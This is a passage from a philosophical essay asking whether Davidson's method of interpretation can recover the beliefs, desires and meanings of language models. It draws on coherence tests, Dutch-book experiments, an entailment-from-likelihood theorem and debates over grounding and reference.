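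Choice prompts can show how much a chooser wavers between two sentences, which is more than Davidson asked for. The traveller's ranking at the baggage desk fit two sets of credences, one giving her luggage a 0.80 probability of being lost and the other 0.72. With the first set, the two luggage sentences differ in desirability by 5 units and the two hotel sentences by 4. With the second, the differences are 3.97 and 5.20. If she wavers more between sentences that are closer in value, as the bell-curve fit assumes when the variances are equal, an observer could decide between the sets by seeing which pair she wavers over more. But that assumption may be false, and the ranking alone can't confirm it.

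### The missing test

An experiment could address these gaps. The prompt would state the chances of each outcome, such as in a draw for a new well in which one village holds three of the ten tickets and another holds two. The sentences would include "The first village wins the well", its negation, "The first village or the second village wins the well", several tautologies, and rewordings of each. The model would choose between two sentences at a time, with each pair shown in both orders, and could answer "no preference". The experiment would also use several versions of the question.

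Suppose the fitted utilities are 1.4 for the first village winning, −0.6 for it not winning, and 0 for the tautology that it wins or doesn't. Davidson's formula then gives (0 + 0.6)/(1.4 + 0.6) = 0.3, which is the right chance. But the model might treat a tautology as pointless to wish for and almost never choose it. If the tautology's utility were −1, the formula would give (−1 + 0.6)/2 = −0.2, which can't be a probability. This kind of failure seems quite likely.

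A second researcher would then receive the results with an unknown symbol in place of each connective. She would apply Davidson's test to "not both" and to rivals such as "neither … nor" and "if … then". The list of sentences would therefore need to include the repetitive compounds that his test uses, built with each connective.

| What to check | Result in favour | Result against |
|---|---|---|
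| Tautologies | All rank level, however worded | Rank depends on length or wording |
| A sentence and its negation | Never on the same side of the tautologies | Both above or both below |
| "One or the other" | Ranks between its parts | Ranks above or below both |
| Welcome facts the model is sure of | Level with the tautologies | Near the top |
| Credences from the formula | Match the stated chances | Outside 0 to 1, or unrelated to the chances |
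| Sentences in code | The researcher picks out "not both" | She rejects it or can't separate it from its rivals |

The first row is the most basic, because the formula has no fixed zero unless tautologies share a common level. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) orders its checks on stated probabilities in a similar way. It first checks whether a model gives an event the same probability under two descriptions, which it treats as a precondition for coherence. It then checks whether the model gives a broader event at least as high a probability as a narrower one, and whether the probabilities of an event and its complement add up to 1.

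A model might pass every row without wanting anyone to have a well, because training could have rewarded each of these choices. But such a model's replies would still have the structure that Davidson's interpreter needs.

### Goldstein's cycle

In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, Goldstein argues that language models can't be fully coherent when they make such choices. An agent compares actions by their expected value, but a language model, in his view, selects the description of an action that is most likely to follow the prompt.

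In his example, a model is uncertain how to rank three actions and spreads its probability over four preference orders. Each of the last three columns counts the orders that support one pairwise choice.

| Order, best first | Probability | A over B | B over C | C over A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | – |
| B, C, A | 0.2 | – | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| C, A, B | 0.2 | 0.2 | – | 0.2 |
| C, B, A | 0.2 | – | – | 0.2 |
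| **Total** | **1.0** | **0.6** | **0.6** | **0.6** |

If the model always gives the likeliest answer, it chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. Anyone could then charge it a small fee for each swap until it is back where it started, which is known as a money pump. The arithmetic is the same as in Condorcet's voting paradox, where majorities can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A even though every voter has a consistent ranking.

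An agent with the same uncertainty who chose by expected value would avoid this. Suppose that in each order the best action is worth 2, the middle one 1 and the worst 0. Then A has an expected value of 0.4 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1, and B and C also come to 1, so the agent would be indifferent and wouldn't pay to swap. Different values might favour one of the actions, but the agent's preferences still couldn't form a cycle, because they would follow the numerical order of the expected values.

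Goldstein's second example is about bets. A and B can't both be true, and the model is unsure which of three hypotheses about their chances is right.

| Hypothesis | Its probability | A | B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| Second | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Third | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| **Likeliest answer** | | **30%** | **40%** | **30%** |
| **Weighted average** | | **21%** | **25%** | **46%** |

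The second and third hypotheses disagree about A and about B but agree about "A or B", so together they outvote the first hypothesis there. The model would buy or sell a bet that pays 100 dollars at 30 dollars for A, 40 for B and 30 for "A or B". A bookmaker sells it the first two bets and buys the third from it, so the model pays 70 dollars and receives 30. If A or B turns out true, the model wins 100 dollars on one bet and pays out 100 on another. If neither is true, no more money changes hands, so it loses 40 dollars in every case. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. Averaging the hypotheses would instead give prices of 21, 25 and 46 dollars, where the third is the sum of the first two, as it should be.

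### What the argument assumes

Goldstein assumes that the model is semantically coherent, that is, that the probabilities of its answers depend on what the questions mean and fit together as those meanings require. He also assumes that each question comes in a separate context and that the model is uncertain which answer about chances or preferences comes next.

Goldstein says that, given semantic coherence, a model will have a cycle somewhere if it spreads its probability over enough orders of preference. But a model can give every order some probability and still have no cycle. If the order A, B, C has a probability of 0.4 and each of the other five orders has 0.12, then A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, all by 0.64 to 0.36. The bell-curve model in *Utility Engineering* never produces a cycle of majorities either, because the outcome with the higher mean always wins more than half the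 time. Experiments can test whether real models resemble the bell-curve model or Goldstein's table, and the low rate of cycles in large models favours the bell curve.

A semantically coherent model can have such a cycle only if its answers vary a good deal on at least one of the pairs. No single order supports more than two of the three choices, so their probabilities add up to at most 2, and at least one of them must be two thirds or less.

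A model that draws its answers at random, as most do, is easier to exploit. Goldstein points out that uncertainty between just two rankings is then enough to make it exploitable. Even with only two actions, the model may pay to swap A for B and, when asked again, pay to swap back.

Goldstein accepts that the problem may disappear if the model answers all the questions in a single context. A capable model that has assigned A a probability of 30 per cent and B 40 per cent can then calculate that "A or B" must be 70 per cent. But this consistency is weaker evidence for an interpreter, because the model may be making each new answer fit the earlier ones, and a different first question might have led to a different ranking.

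Another reply is that a model that reasons before it answers can write down the three hypotheses, work out the average and state it, so its most likely final answer is the one based on expected value. The evidence for this is mixed. Reasoning raised the share of ladders that Ajayi and colleagues found in order from 25.3 to 58.2 per cent for GPT-5.4 Nano, from 54.1 to 74.3 for Mini, and from 41.3 to 58.6 for the full model. But it lowered the share for the post-trained GLM-4.5 from 79.5 to 70.7 per cent.

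One can also reply that some incoherence is tolerable, since people's preferences may be intransitive and we still explain what they do by what they believe and want. Goldstein agrees that we shouldn't require perfect coherence. But he thinks we can describe people as roughly maximising expected value, apart from noise and some particular biases, whereas a model's token probabilities explain what it does better than that description would.

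But the two explanations can both be true. The probability of choosing an option could rise with its expected value, even though token probabilities aren't themselves expected values. In the Boltzmann rule, for instance, the log-odds of choosing one option over another are proportional to the difference in their utilities, so the odds multiply along a chain. If a model prefers A to B by 3 to 2, and B to C by 3 to 2, it should prefer A to C by 9 to 4. The model in Goldstein's table breaks the rule, because it prefers C to A by 3 to 2, but a real model might follow it, a possibility Goldstein leaves open. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the Boltzmann rule, plus a fixed rate of random lapses, to estimate models' preferences from a series of economic choices.

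### Betting against real models

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measured how much a bettor could win from 15 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. For each stock and date, they asked each model 14 questions, each in a separate session, about the probability that the stock's return on the next day would fall in a given range. They calculated the largest profit per unit staked that a bettor could guarantee, whatever the stock did.

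In one case, the stated probabilities were 0.4000 and 0.3833 for two neighbouring ranges and 0.8167 for the two together. The first two add up to only 0.7833, so the bettor can make a sure profit of about 0.011 per unit staked. On the same measure, Goldstein's imaginary model loses 40 dollars on bets with a total stake of 300, or 0.133 per unit. The average for real models ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. (The comparison is rough, because a bettor with 14 events to choose from has more opportunities than one with three.)

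When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions to GPT-OSS-120B in a single query, the guaranteed profit fell almost to zero. This supports the reply about a shared context. But they also found that when the questions were put in separate sessions, 95 per cent of the model's answers were identical across five attempts. So the model was not wavering between hypotheses in the way Goldstein describes. Most of its incoherence must come from stable answers that are inconsistent with each other, which a semantically coherent model wouldn't give.

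Two of their other findings are problems for anyone who hopes to run Davidson's procedure. Incoherence increased when the questions included compounds, such as whether two stocks would both fall within certain ranges, and Davidson's interpreter relies on compounds throughout. It also increased when the prompt contained irrelevant remarks, for example that the user's phone battery was at 70 per cent.

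In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, Dragonevskiy (2026) proves that even a perfect predictor of text can be exploited across contexts. Suppose one author always asserts a claim, another always denies it, and the style of a question shows which of them is probably writing. The predictor gives the claim a probability of 0.7 after one style and 0.3 after the other. Each figure is correct as a prediction of the text, but someone who buys a bet on the claim at 0.3 and sells it at 0.7 gains 0.4 whether or not the claim is true. A model that reported its probabilities exactly would still have this problem, because it doesn't depend on choosing the most likely answer. In tests on small open models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, Dragonevskiy found guaranteed profits of up to 0.15 per unit staked from negations and from changes in question format.

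All these bets test credences. Andrews's *Revealed Rationality* (2026) proposes testing credences and utilities together, which is closer to what Davidson wanted. The model would receive a budget and a list of possible states of the world, and could buy claims that each pay one unit of money if a particular state occurs. The researcher would vary the prices and record how the model divides its budget. A theorem by Federico Echenique and Kota Saito gives a condition that these purchases meet exactly when a single set of credences and a single utility function could explain them all. The utility function must be one on which extra money is never worth more to someone who has more of it. Andrews writes that such tests on language models "appear not to exist". He also points out that a model could pass with absurd beliefs and terrible aims, since the test checks only that its beliefs and aims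 fit together. Davidson's interpreter couldn't use these claims, because they are wagers.

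## Can the meanings of sentences be recovered from their likelihoods alone?

Verdict prompts, choice prompts and bets all need an experimenter who already knows the language. An interpreter who doesn't know it can still read log-probabilities, and could use them as a record of what people tend to say after a given sentence, even though they don't measure preferences or credences. For example, after "It is raining heavily", a speaker will seldom add "It is raining", because her listener already knows that. The second sentence's low likelihood results from what the two sentences mean, so it is a clue to their meanings.

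William Merrill, Alex Warstadt and Tal Linzen turned this idea into a theorem about entailment in 2022. One sentence entails another if the second is true in every situation where the first is. They imagined a perfect language model, which gives every text the exact probability that people will write it, and asked whether one could tell from these probabilities which sentences entail which.

### Speakers who are truthful and avoid redundancy

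The theorem assumes that each writer has a belief state, a complete view of how things are. She writes only sentences that are true according to it, and at some point she stops. Belief states differ between writers, and the model is trained only on the texts, so the probability of a text is an average over the belief states *w* that its writer might have.

In the simplest version, the writer repeatedly picks at random among the sentences she believes and the option to stop. Suppose that a third of writers believe it is raining heavily, a third that it is raining lightly, and a third that it is dry, and that the language has only the sentences "It is raining heavily" and "It is raining". A writer who believes it is raining heavily has three options at each step, so the probability that a text begins "It is raining heavily. It is raining." is 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/27. The probability that a text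 begins with "It is raining heavily" twice is also 1/27. For such writers, *x* entails *y* exactly when *x* followed by *y* is as probable as *x* followed by *x*. "It is raining" does not entail "It is raining heavily", and "It is raining. It is raining heavily." has a probability of 1/27, while "It is raining" said twice has a probability of 13/108. The repetition is over three times as probable because writers who believe it is raining lightly can produce it too.

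Nobody talks like that, so the main theorem uses speakers who weigh what a sentence tells the listener against the effort of saying it. The theorem's authors call them Gricean, after the philosopher Paul Grice. Having said *x*, such a speaker says *y* next with a probability proportional to

$$\exp\big(\alpha\, I(y \mid x; w) - c(y)\big)$$

Here *c*(*y*) is the effort of saying *y*, and *I* is the information *y* adds, measured as the logarithm of the factor by which *y* raises the listener's probability for the speaker's actual belief state. The number α sets how much the speaker cares about informing the listener. She never says anything she believes is false, because that would lower the listener's probability for her belief state to zero.

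If *x* entails *y*, then *y* adds nothing after *x*, and only effort counts. Stopping adds nothing either. So whatever the speaker's belief state, the odds of saying *y* rather than stopping depend only on the effort of each. The odds are the same after *y* itself, since repeating a sentence is just as redundant. With $ for the end of the text, this gives

$$\frac{p(xy)}{p(x\$)} = \frac{p(yy)}{p(y\$)}$$

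whenever *x* entails *y*. The equation mentions only texts and their probabilities. Its right-hand side measures how readily people say *y* when it is pointless, which cancels the effect of *y*'s length, one of the things that spoiled the ranking by log-probability.

### The equation in three belief states

This example uses the same three belief states and sets α to 2. Effort multiplies the weight of "It is raining" by 0.2, the weight of "It is raining heavily" by 0.1, and the weight of stopping by 1. The listener begins with a probability of 1/3 for each state and drops the states that the speaker's words rule out.

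A speaker who believes in heavy rain can raise the listener's probability for her state from 1/3 to 1 by saying "It is raining heavily". That is a factor of 3, so the weight is 3² × 0.1 = 0.9. "It is raining" raises it only to 1/2, for a weight of 1.5² × 0.2 = 0.45, and stopping has a weight of 1. Once she has said that it is raining heavily, the weights are 0.1 for repeating it, 0.2 for "It is raining" and 1 for stopping, so she adds "It is raining" about 15 per cent of the time. (In a real language, thousands of informative sentences would compete with it, and its share would be far smaller.) Averaging over the three states gives these probabilities:

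| First sentence | Then stops | Then "It is raining" | Then "It is raining heavily" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It is raining heavily" | 0.0982 | 0.0196 | 0.0098 |
| "It is raining" | 0.1261 | 0.0252 | 0.0160 |

According to the test, heavy rain entails rain, because the left side of the equation (0.0196/0.0982) and the right side (0.0252/0.1261) are both 0.20. By the same test, rain does not entail heavy rain, because the left side is then 0.0160/0.1261, or 0.127, and the right side is 0.0098/0.0982, or 0.100.

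According to the original theorem, the equation holds *only* if *x* entails *y*. In 2023, Benjamin Spector and Emmanuel Chemla found a mistake in that half of the proof. For example, only someone in Hawaii can truthfully say "I'm not in North America" followed by "I'm in a US state". Few people who say the first sentence can truthfully add the second, but those who can have a strong reason to, because it is so informative. These two effects can balance, and then the pair passes the test even though the first sentence doesn't entail the second. The theorem's authors think such near contradictions may be rare compared with entailments. But the effects can also balance in situations that aren't rare. If α is about 1.4 in the rain example, both sides of the second comparison come to 0.10, and the test wrongly counts rain as entailing heavy rain.

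If the test for entailment were reliable, an interpreter could use it to find the word for "and", because "*p* and *q*" entails both *p* and *q*, and every sentence that entails both of them also entails it. She could also find "not", since not-*p* is entailed by exactly the sentences that never follow *p*. So likelihoods that fail Davidson's test for "not both" might still identify the connectives in another way.

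She would also need less charity than Davidson asks for. The writers have to be sincere and consistent, but they needn't be right about the weather. They do have to disagree, because the theorem assumes that every possible belief state occurs in some writer. If all writers and readers took it for granted that rain comes from clouds, "It is raining" would seem to entail "There are clouds", and the interpreter couldn't tell a shared belief from a matter of meaning.

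Counting sentences in real text won't supply the probabilities the theorem needs. The paper that proved the theorem estimates that four-word sentences would need about 10 billion training sentences, roughly what GPT-3 had, and that ten-word sentences would need about 10 million times as many. A language model can estimate the probability of texts that nobody has written, but training does little to make its estimates accurate for *yy*, the sentence *y* written twice in a row, because people hardly ever repeat a sentence that way. On an artificial language with three belief states, simple models separated entailed from non-entailed pairs to some extent.

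### The test on real text

Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, tried the test on English. They used the logarithm of the equation as a score:

$$\log p(xy) - \log p(x\$) - \log p(yy) + \log p(y\$)$$

In theory, a score of 0 means that one sentence entails the other, and a higher score means that it does not. In the rain example, the two scores are 0 and 0.24. They computed the score with twelve models, from a GPT-2 with 117 million parameters to a Llama 2 with 70 billion, on four collections of sentence pairs that crowd workers built for research on entailment. The largest collection has nearly 400,000 pairs.

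The score separated the entailed pairs from the others well above chance, though far from perfectly. However, entailed pairs scored higher, the reverse of what was predicted, so people seem more likely to write a sentence if it follows from what they have just written. Leaving out contradictions, which should be unlikely under any theory, didn't change this. Models that predicted text better also did better on the reversed test. When the researchers fitted the weights of the four terms to labelled pairs instead of assuming them, most of the signs were also reversed.

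They also wrote sentence pairs from templates, each for one kind of entailment, and here the direction varied.

| First sentence | Follows | Doesn't follow | Direction that worked better |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I saw James." | "I saw James or Olivia." | "I saw James and Olivia." | Original |
| "At least two of the crops failed." | "At least one of the crops failed." | "At least three of the crops failed." | Mostly original |
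| "All of the crops failed." | "Some of the crops failed." | "None of the crops failed." | Reversed |
| "Olivia saw Mia." | "Mia was seen." | "Olivia was seen." | Reversed |
| "Liam baked Noah a cake." | "Liam baked a cake." | "Liam baked Noah." | Reversed |

The third row is weak evidence against the theorem, because "None of the crops failed" contradicts the first sentence and should be unlikely on either view. The last row isn't much stronger, because Liam would have to be doing something implausible to Noah. The fourth row is a real problem for the theorem, since someone who saw Mia may well have been seen too.

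Merrill, Wu and colleagues measured how often people write redundant sentences. They took runs of six sentences from books, news, encyclopedia articles, reviews and online answers, and used two classifiers and a check by hand to find cases where the first five entail the sixth. The share ranged from 0.24 per cent in Wikipedia to 1.88 per cent in a collection of news. A Gricean speaker would almost never write such a sentence. If every redundant sentence has an equally long alternative that carries 10 units of information (using natural logarithms), the redundant one should turn up at most once in about 22,000 sentences. The observed shares are roughly 50 to 400 times higher.

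About 44 per cent of these sentences were repetitions. For example, one reviewer complains that his beer came with a lemon in it, then adds that it was a lemon, not an orange. Another 36 per cent were summaries or conclusions, such as "Fairly disappointed in the oysters" after several sentences about how watery the oysters were.

Repetition would make sense if speakers worry that listeners miss things. Merrill, Wu and colleagues worked out a version of the test for such speakers, which repeats the first sentence several times so that nobody could have missed it. This version should have worked in the original direction, but it didn't. The reversed version improved, but padding the text with blank spaces helped nearly as much, so the gain probably came from the extra computation that longer inputs allow.

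They put more trust in explanations. Perhaps a conclusion takes less effort to process after the reasons for it, so that the effort *c*(*y*) should depend on what came before. Write Δ(*x*, *y*) for the effort that *x* saves on *y*, and *E*(*x*, *y*) for the score that the original theory predicts. The measured score is then

$$E(x,y) + \Delta(x,y) - \Delta(y,y)$$

and if sentences often explain what they entail, Δ(*x*, *y*) can push the score of entailed pairs above the rest. As a check, they put an irrelevant sentence into the premise, as in "Olivia lives in Paris. James lives in Tokyo. Olivia lives in France." The scores fell in the largest models, as the account predicts, but not consistently in smaller ones. They call this weak evidence, and the account doesn't yet explain which constructions should reverse.

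Shared topic might also explain the test's results. Models tend to give a high probability to any word that suits the topic, as they did with the medication that "discovered" a cure, and a sentence that follows from another is usually on the same topic. The researchers compared their test with a baseline for length, but that wouldn't remove an effect of shared words. The original direction did better in the templates about James and about numbers, where the right and wrong sentences contain nearly the same words. The passives don't fit this explanation, so it can't account for all the results.

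The reversal could also come from models' errors rather than writers' habits, as Merrill, Wu and colleagues acknowledge. The theorem assumes a perfect model, and older models were not perfect. *Large-scale cloze evaluation reveals that token prediction tasks are neither lexically nor semantically aligned* (2024) compared GPT-2, RoBERTa and Pythia with people who filled in the next word of a text, and found that most models gave people's answers far too little probability, often by several orders of magnitude. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) reports modest to high correlations between people's answers and models' predictions. A correlation is enough to rank next words roughly, but the equation needs four accurate probabilities.

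### Saying one thing after another, and taking it as evidence

Davidson's interpreter needs evidential support as well as entailment, and evidential support shows in how the speaker's credences change together. A language model's probability for one sentence given another looks similar. But it is the probability of *saying* one sentence after saying the other, which can differ greatly from a conditional credence, as the rain example shows.

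| | "It is raining", given "It is raining heavily" | "It is raining heavily", given "It is raining" |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the second sentence is true if the first is | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Chance that the speaker believes it, once she has said the first | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| Chance that she says it next | 0.15 | 0.10 |

The 0.50 falls to 0.38 because a speaker who believed there was heavy rain would often have said so straight away. It then falls to 0.10 because even a speaker who believes there was heavy rain adds this only a quarter of the time.

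Someone who knew the rule these speakers follow could work backwards. Dividing the unrounded last figure, 0.095, by 0.25 gives 0.38, and correcting for how readily each kind of speaker opens with "It is raining" gives 0.50. So a theory of why people say things connects the two kinds of probability, but it has to be detailed, because the corrections depend on α and on the effort each sentence takes. Reporting bias would need a similar correction.

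Even then, the 0.50 means only that half of the speakers who believe it is raining believe it is raining heavily. It is not any speaker's credence, because every speaker in the example is certain how hard it is raining. None of them treats rain as evidence of heavy rain. To recover evidential support, the theory would need speakers who are unsure and who change their minds.

Writers sometimes argue for a conclusion, which shows what they count as evidence. In one Wikipedia passage from the study of redundancy, the writer argues that Glaucosaurus, an extinct animal, belongs to neither of two groups and concludes, "So, it is very likely to be an edaphosaur." If conclusions are easier to process after their reasons, then *y* may be more likely after *x* partly because writers think *x* supports *y*. An interpreter would still have to separate this effect from those of a shared topic, a habit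 of summarising, and repetition.

### What text alone can't settle

Even a complete and correct list of entailments would not determine what the sentences are about. Suppose the three states in the rain example were instead sprinting, jogging and resting, and the sentences meant "She is sprinting" and "She is running". All the numbers would stay the same. Davidson's interpreter can tell the two languages apart because she sees whether the speaker is looking at a downpour or a runner, but a list of string probabilities doesn't include that information.

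Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a broader objection of this sort in 2020. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), they argued that meaning is a relation between expressions and what people intend to communicate with them, so language models can't learn it from the expressions alone. One reply is that texts contain indirect clues to meaning. For instance, programmers write tests stating that two expressions have the same value, and these statements are usually true.

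Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, studied how far such clues go. Their learner may ask, as often as it likes but only finitely many times, whether two expressions have the same value in a given context. If every expression has one fixed value, as "2+6" does, this is enough. The learner runs through all possible strings in a fixed order until it reaches the first one equal to the expression, and uses that string's position in the list as the expression's meaning. Two expressions then get the same number exactly when they have the same value. (The learner never needs to know that "2+6" has anything to do with eight things, so this success is of the same limited kind as a list of entailments.)

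If the value of an expression depends on context, the learner can fail. For example, a language might have a secret number *M*, which may be infinite, and the expression "*n* is less than *M*", where the context supplies *n*. The learner has to determine whether this is always true. If it checks every *n* up to 1,000 and gets "true" each time, *M* could be infinite, but it could also be 1,001. The same problem arises wherever the learner stops, so no finite number of questions settles what the expression means.

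Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues say that they prove nothing about natural languages, though they expect those to be harder. Their result is less damaging to Davidson than it may seem, because it requires the learner to be right in every context. Even an interpreter who could watch the speakers would have only finitely many observations, and Davidson expects her to hold a theory until evidence turns up against it. The swap between rain and running is a more serious problem for learning from text, since even infinitely many string probabilities wouldn't rule it out.

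### Whose meanings come out

The reversed test shows most clearly how much depends on what we assume about writers. A high score counts against entailment if writers avoid redundancy, but in favour of it if they like to sum up. Merrill, Wu and colleagues could tell which direction worked because people who understood the sentence pairs had labelled them. Davidson's interpreter has no such labels. She could try both directions and keep the one that gives sensible results, such as *x* entailing *z* whenever *x* entails *y* and *y* entails *z*. But the correct direction differs between constructions, so neither choice would be right throughout.

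Likelihoods can therefore be evidence about meaning, but only when combined with assumptions about what the writers believe, what they want to convey and how much effort they will make. The meanings recovered this way are the writers' meanings. A perfect model of their texts would yield the same entailments whether or not the model itself believed or meant anything. Recovering meaning is less secure with models trained further on human feedback because, as Merrill, Wu and colleagues note, the theory may fit them less well.

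## Is there a speaker for Davidson's interpreter to interpret?

Davidson's interpreter tries to work out what the speaker of a set of sentences believes, wants and means. When a language model produces the sentences, it isn't obvious that there is a speaker, or what the speaker would be.

### Believing a sentence and having a reason to say it

In "Expressing Evaluations", a 1984 lecture reprinted in *Problems of Rationality*, Davidson distinguishes a speaker's attitudes to her sentences, such as believing them or wanting them to be true, from the attitudes that prompt her to utter them. He argues that an interpreter needs to start from the attitudes to sentences rather than from what people say, because what prompts an utterance has no rule-governed connection with what the words mean.

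In one of Davidson's examples, a man tells Ellen, "This pig is fat." He wants her to take his words as true if and only if the pig he points to is fat, to see that he is asserting this, and to buy the pig. He might have sold it just as well with an imperative, "Look how fat this pig is", or a question, "Isn't this a fat pig?" One sentence can also serve many purposes while keeping the same literal meaning. "You are a bull" can be an insult about stubbornness, a joke about the stock market or a way of showing that the speaker remembers someone's birthday.

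People say "It is foggy" to tell others that it is foggy, but also to tease someone, to tell a story or to bore a neighbour. One might reply that some sentences are made for a particular use, as this one seems made for the first, but Davidson thinks nobody has explained in what sense the other uses are less proper. When an English speaker says the sentence to other English speakers, the only guaranteed purpose is that they interpret it as true if and only if it is foggy.

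This counts against likelihood as basic evidence. A sentence's likelihood in a context combines the effects of all the purposes for which anyone might say it there. If a rule tied purposes to meanings, an interpreter could work back from how often people say "It is foggy" to what it means. Without such a rule, she has to know the purposes first. The theorem about entailment avoided this problem only by assuming a rule, namely that all writers are sincere and want to be informative with little effort.

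Yet Davidson still needs utterances, because his interpreter can't come to understand a speaker unless she can often tell whether he believes the sentence he is uttering or wishes it were true. No single utterance has to reveal this, and Davidson warns against relying too much on sincere, literal assertion, which he thinks is not very common. The interpreter can also detect a speaker's attitude in other ways. For example, a man who says "Lovely weather" while struggling with an umbrella shows that he holds the sentence false. If a model only produces text, its interpreter has no such behaviour or surroundings to observe.

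### A conversation through a screen

Davidson took up that situation in his 1990 essay "Turing's Test". Alan Turing had proposed forty years earlier that a questioner exchange typed messages with a person and a computer and try to tell which was which. Davidson removes the person because he wants to know whether the computer thinks, not how well it imitates someone. The questioner now faces a single object that gives sensible answers in what looks like English.

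Davidson grants that the answers can't be an accident and that thought must be responsible for them. But the thought may belong to a programmer who understood English and set up the connections between words, while the object only manipulates the words' forms. In that case, the programmer gave the answers their meaning, and the object means nothing by them.

The questioner can't rule this out, because the screen hides how the object's words are connected with things. Davidson's complaint is that she has too little outward evidence, not that her evidence is only outward. She needs to see events herself and see which answers they lead to. In his words, there must be "a three-way interaction among object, interrogator, and a shared world".

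Even watching the object may not be enough, because its past matters too. Davidson imagines someone who says "That's a dog" when he sees a dog, but who learned the word from creatures called cogs, which look exactly like dogs. His word applies to cogs, so he is mistaken when he uses it of a dog. A computer with sensors might likewise produce "That's a dog" whenever a dog is in range, only because somebody built it to. We can usually assume that people learned their words in the ordinary way, but we have to find out how a machine acquired its responses.

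In a footnote to the essay, Davidson explains that for the questioner to find the object's dispositions with words similar to hers, the two must be disposed to hold the same sentences true. They don't have to utter the same words in the same conditions. So even if a model matched a person's utterance probabilities exactly, that wouldn't show that it shares her language.

### What cameras and tools add

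Davidson was thinking of a computer that somebody had programmed with connections between words. A current language model acquires such connections in training rather than from a programmer, so if anyone supplied their meaning, it was the millions of people who wrote the training text.

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that a text-only model is less cut off from the world than it seems. Cats are causally linked to the model's activations, because they cause people to write about them and this writing shapes the activations. A state can also represent something that neither causes it nor results from it. For example, a barometer reading represents a coming storm, though a fall in air pressure causes both. They add that objections based on a model's lack of senses are fragile, because models such as GPT-4o and Gemini process images and text together.

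With a model that takes images, an interpreter could begin to do what Davidson asks. She and the model could both receive the same view from a window. Suppose an unknown string has a log-probability of −4 after a picture of a downpour and −11 after a picture of a runner on a dry road, and another string has the reverse. She now has evidence about which string concerns rain and which concerns running that she couldn't have got from any amount of text. Since she compares each string with itself across the two pictures, its length doesn't matter.

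But these numbers still measure what people are likely to say about a picture. A photograph of a yellow banana may make "breakfast" more likely than "yellow". The camera gives the sentences shared causes, but their likelihoods don't show what the model holds true.

The model's history gives more reason to think there is a speaker than the history of Davidson's rigged computer does. Dogs cause photographs of dogs, so a model that learned the word "dog" partly from captioned photographs learned it partly through a kind of contact with samples of dogs. In "Representation and Interpretation", also from 1990, Davidson says that an artefact can have thoughts only if it has learned from causal interactions with the world. It isn't clear whether training on a fixed collection of photographs would satisfy him, since he admits he doesn't know exactly what kind of history thought requires.

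Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe an argument by Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Millière that having senses or a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model's internal states to represent the world. They hold that a state represents something in the world if training selected the state for carrying information about it. Post-training that rewards factual accuracy could select such states in a model that has only ever processed text, while training on images might fail to do so.

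When a model can use tools to run programs, send messages or open valves, the interpreter can see what the model brings about and whether it tries another way after a failure. This behavior is closer to evidence of desire than any list of sentence probabilities is.

But Davidson sets a high standard for desire. He doubts that a chess computer wants to win, because wanting to win requires a general idea of winning and other desires that can compete with this one. He makes a similar point about a computer that gives the departure time of a flight from Turin but has no information about what a flight is or where Turin is. Current models have plenty of this background information, but it is harder to say whether they have enough desires. Millière and Buckner cite Patrick Butlin's view that a system is an agent if it can learn to select outputs that serve a goal over several steps, but has desires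 only if it has also learned a coherent set of goals. Many systems built on language models arguably meet the condition for agency, but designers specify most of their goals.

So the argument of "Turing's Test" still rules out interpreting the models of 2026 from the log-probabilities of text alone, but it doesn't rule out interpreting them if the interpreter watches them deal with things she can also observe.

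### A new name for Robespierre

People who deny that language models have beliefs or desires need another explanation of the text that models produce. The psychologist Alison Gopnik has suggested that a language model is a cultural technology, like a library or a printing press. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, defend this view and then describe a problem for it.

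A photocopied page about Shakespeare has derivative meaning: it refers to Shakespeare because the page's author did, even if the page fell into the copier by accident. Lederman and Mahowald argue that a new sentence can have derivative meaning too. For example, a program that swaps names might turn "Shakespeare was born in 1564" into "Barack Obama was born in 1564". The new sentence is false, and perhaps nobody has ever thought it, but it makes sense because the program preserves the structure of a sentence that somebody wrote. A program that drew single words at random might produce the same string by luck, but they judge that this string would mean nothing as a whole. They think language models are more like the name-swapping program, since a model trained on gibberish would produce gibberish.

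They then asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4, to pick a historical person, invent an unrelated name for them and give true facts about them without revealing who they were. ChatGPT described "Marion Starlight", who wrote a pamphlet against the French monarchy, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, but presumably nobody had used it for him before, so there was no earlier reference for the model to inherit.

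Perhaps the reference comes from some other person's intentions. Lederman and Mahowald consider four possibilities:

- **The people who rated the model's replies.** But they expect that a model without such training could do the task well enough too.
- **The model's creators.** But a team might have built the same model only to measure sentence probabilities.
- **The user.** But a program that writes random prompts might have produced this one by chance.
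- **The reader.** They find this the most promising option, but it makes it hard to explain why words that the wind has blown into sand mean nothing, since a reader could understand those too.

It is simpler to suppose that ChatGPT intended the name to refer to Robespierre. According to interpretationism, a view that Lederman and Mahowald associate with Davidson and Daniel Dennett, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them, and is rational, explains its behaviour well. A desire for coffee explains a purchase much more simply than cell biology does, with little loss of accuracy. A desire to reach the ground doesn't explain an apple's fall well, because gravity is just as simple and predicts more. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that anyone who finds interpretationism at all credible should become more confident that language models have beliefs,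 desires and intentions. They don't try to prove interpretationism itself.

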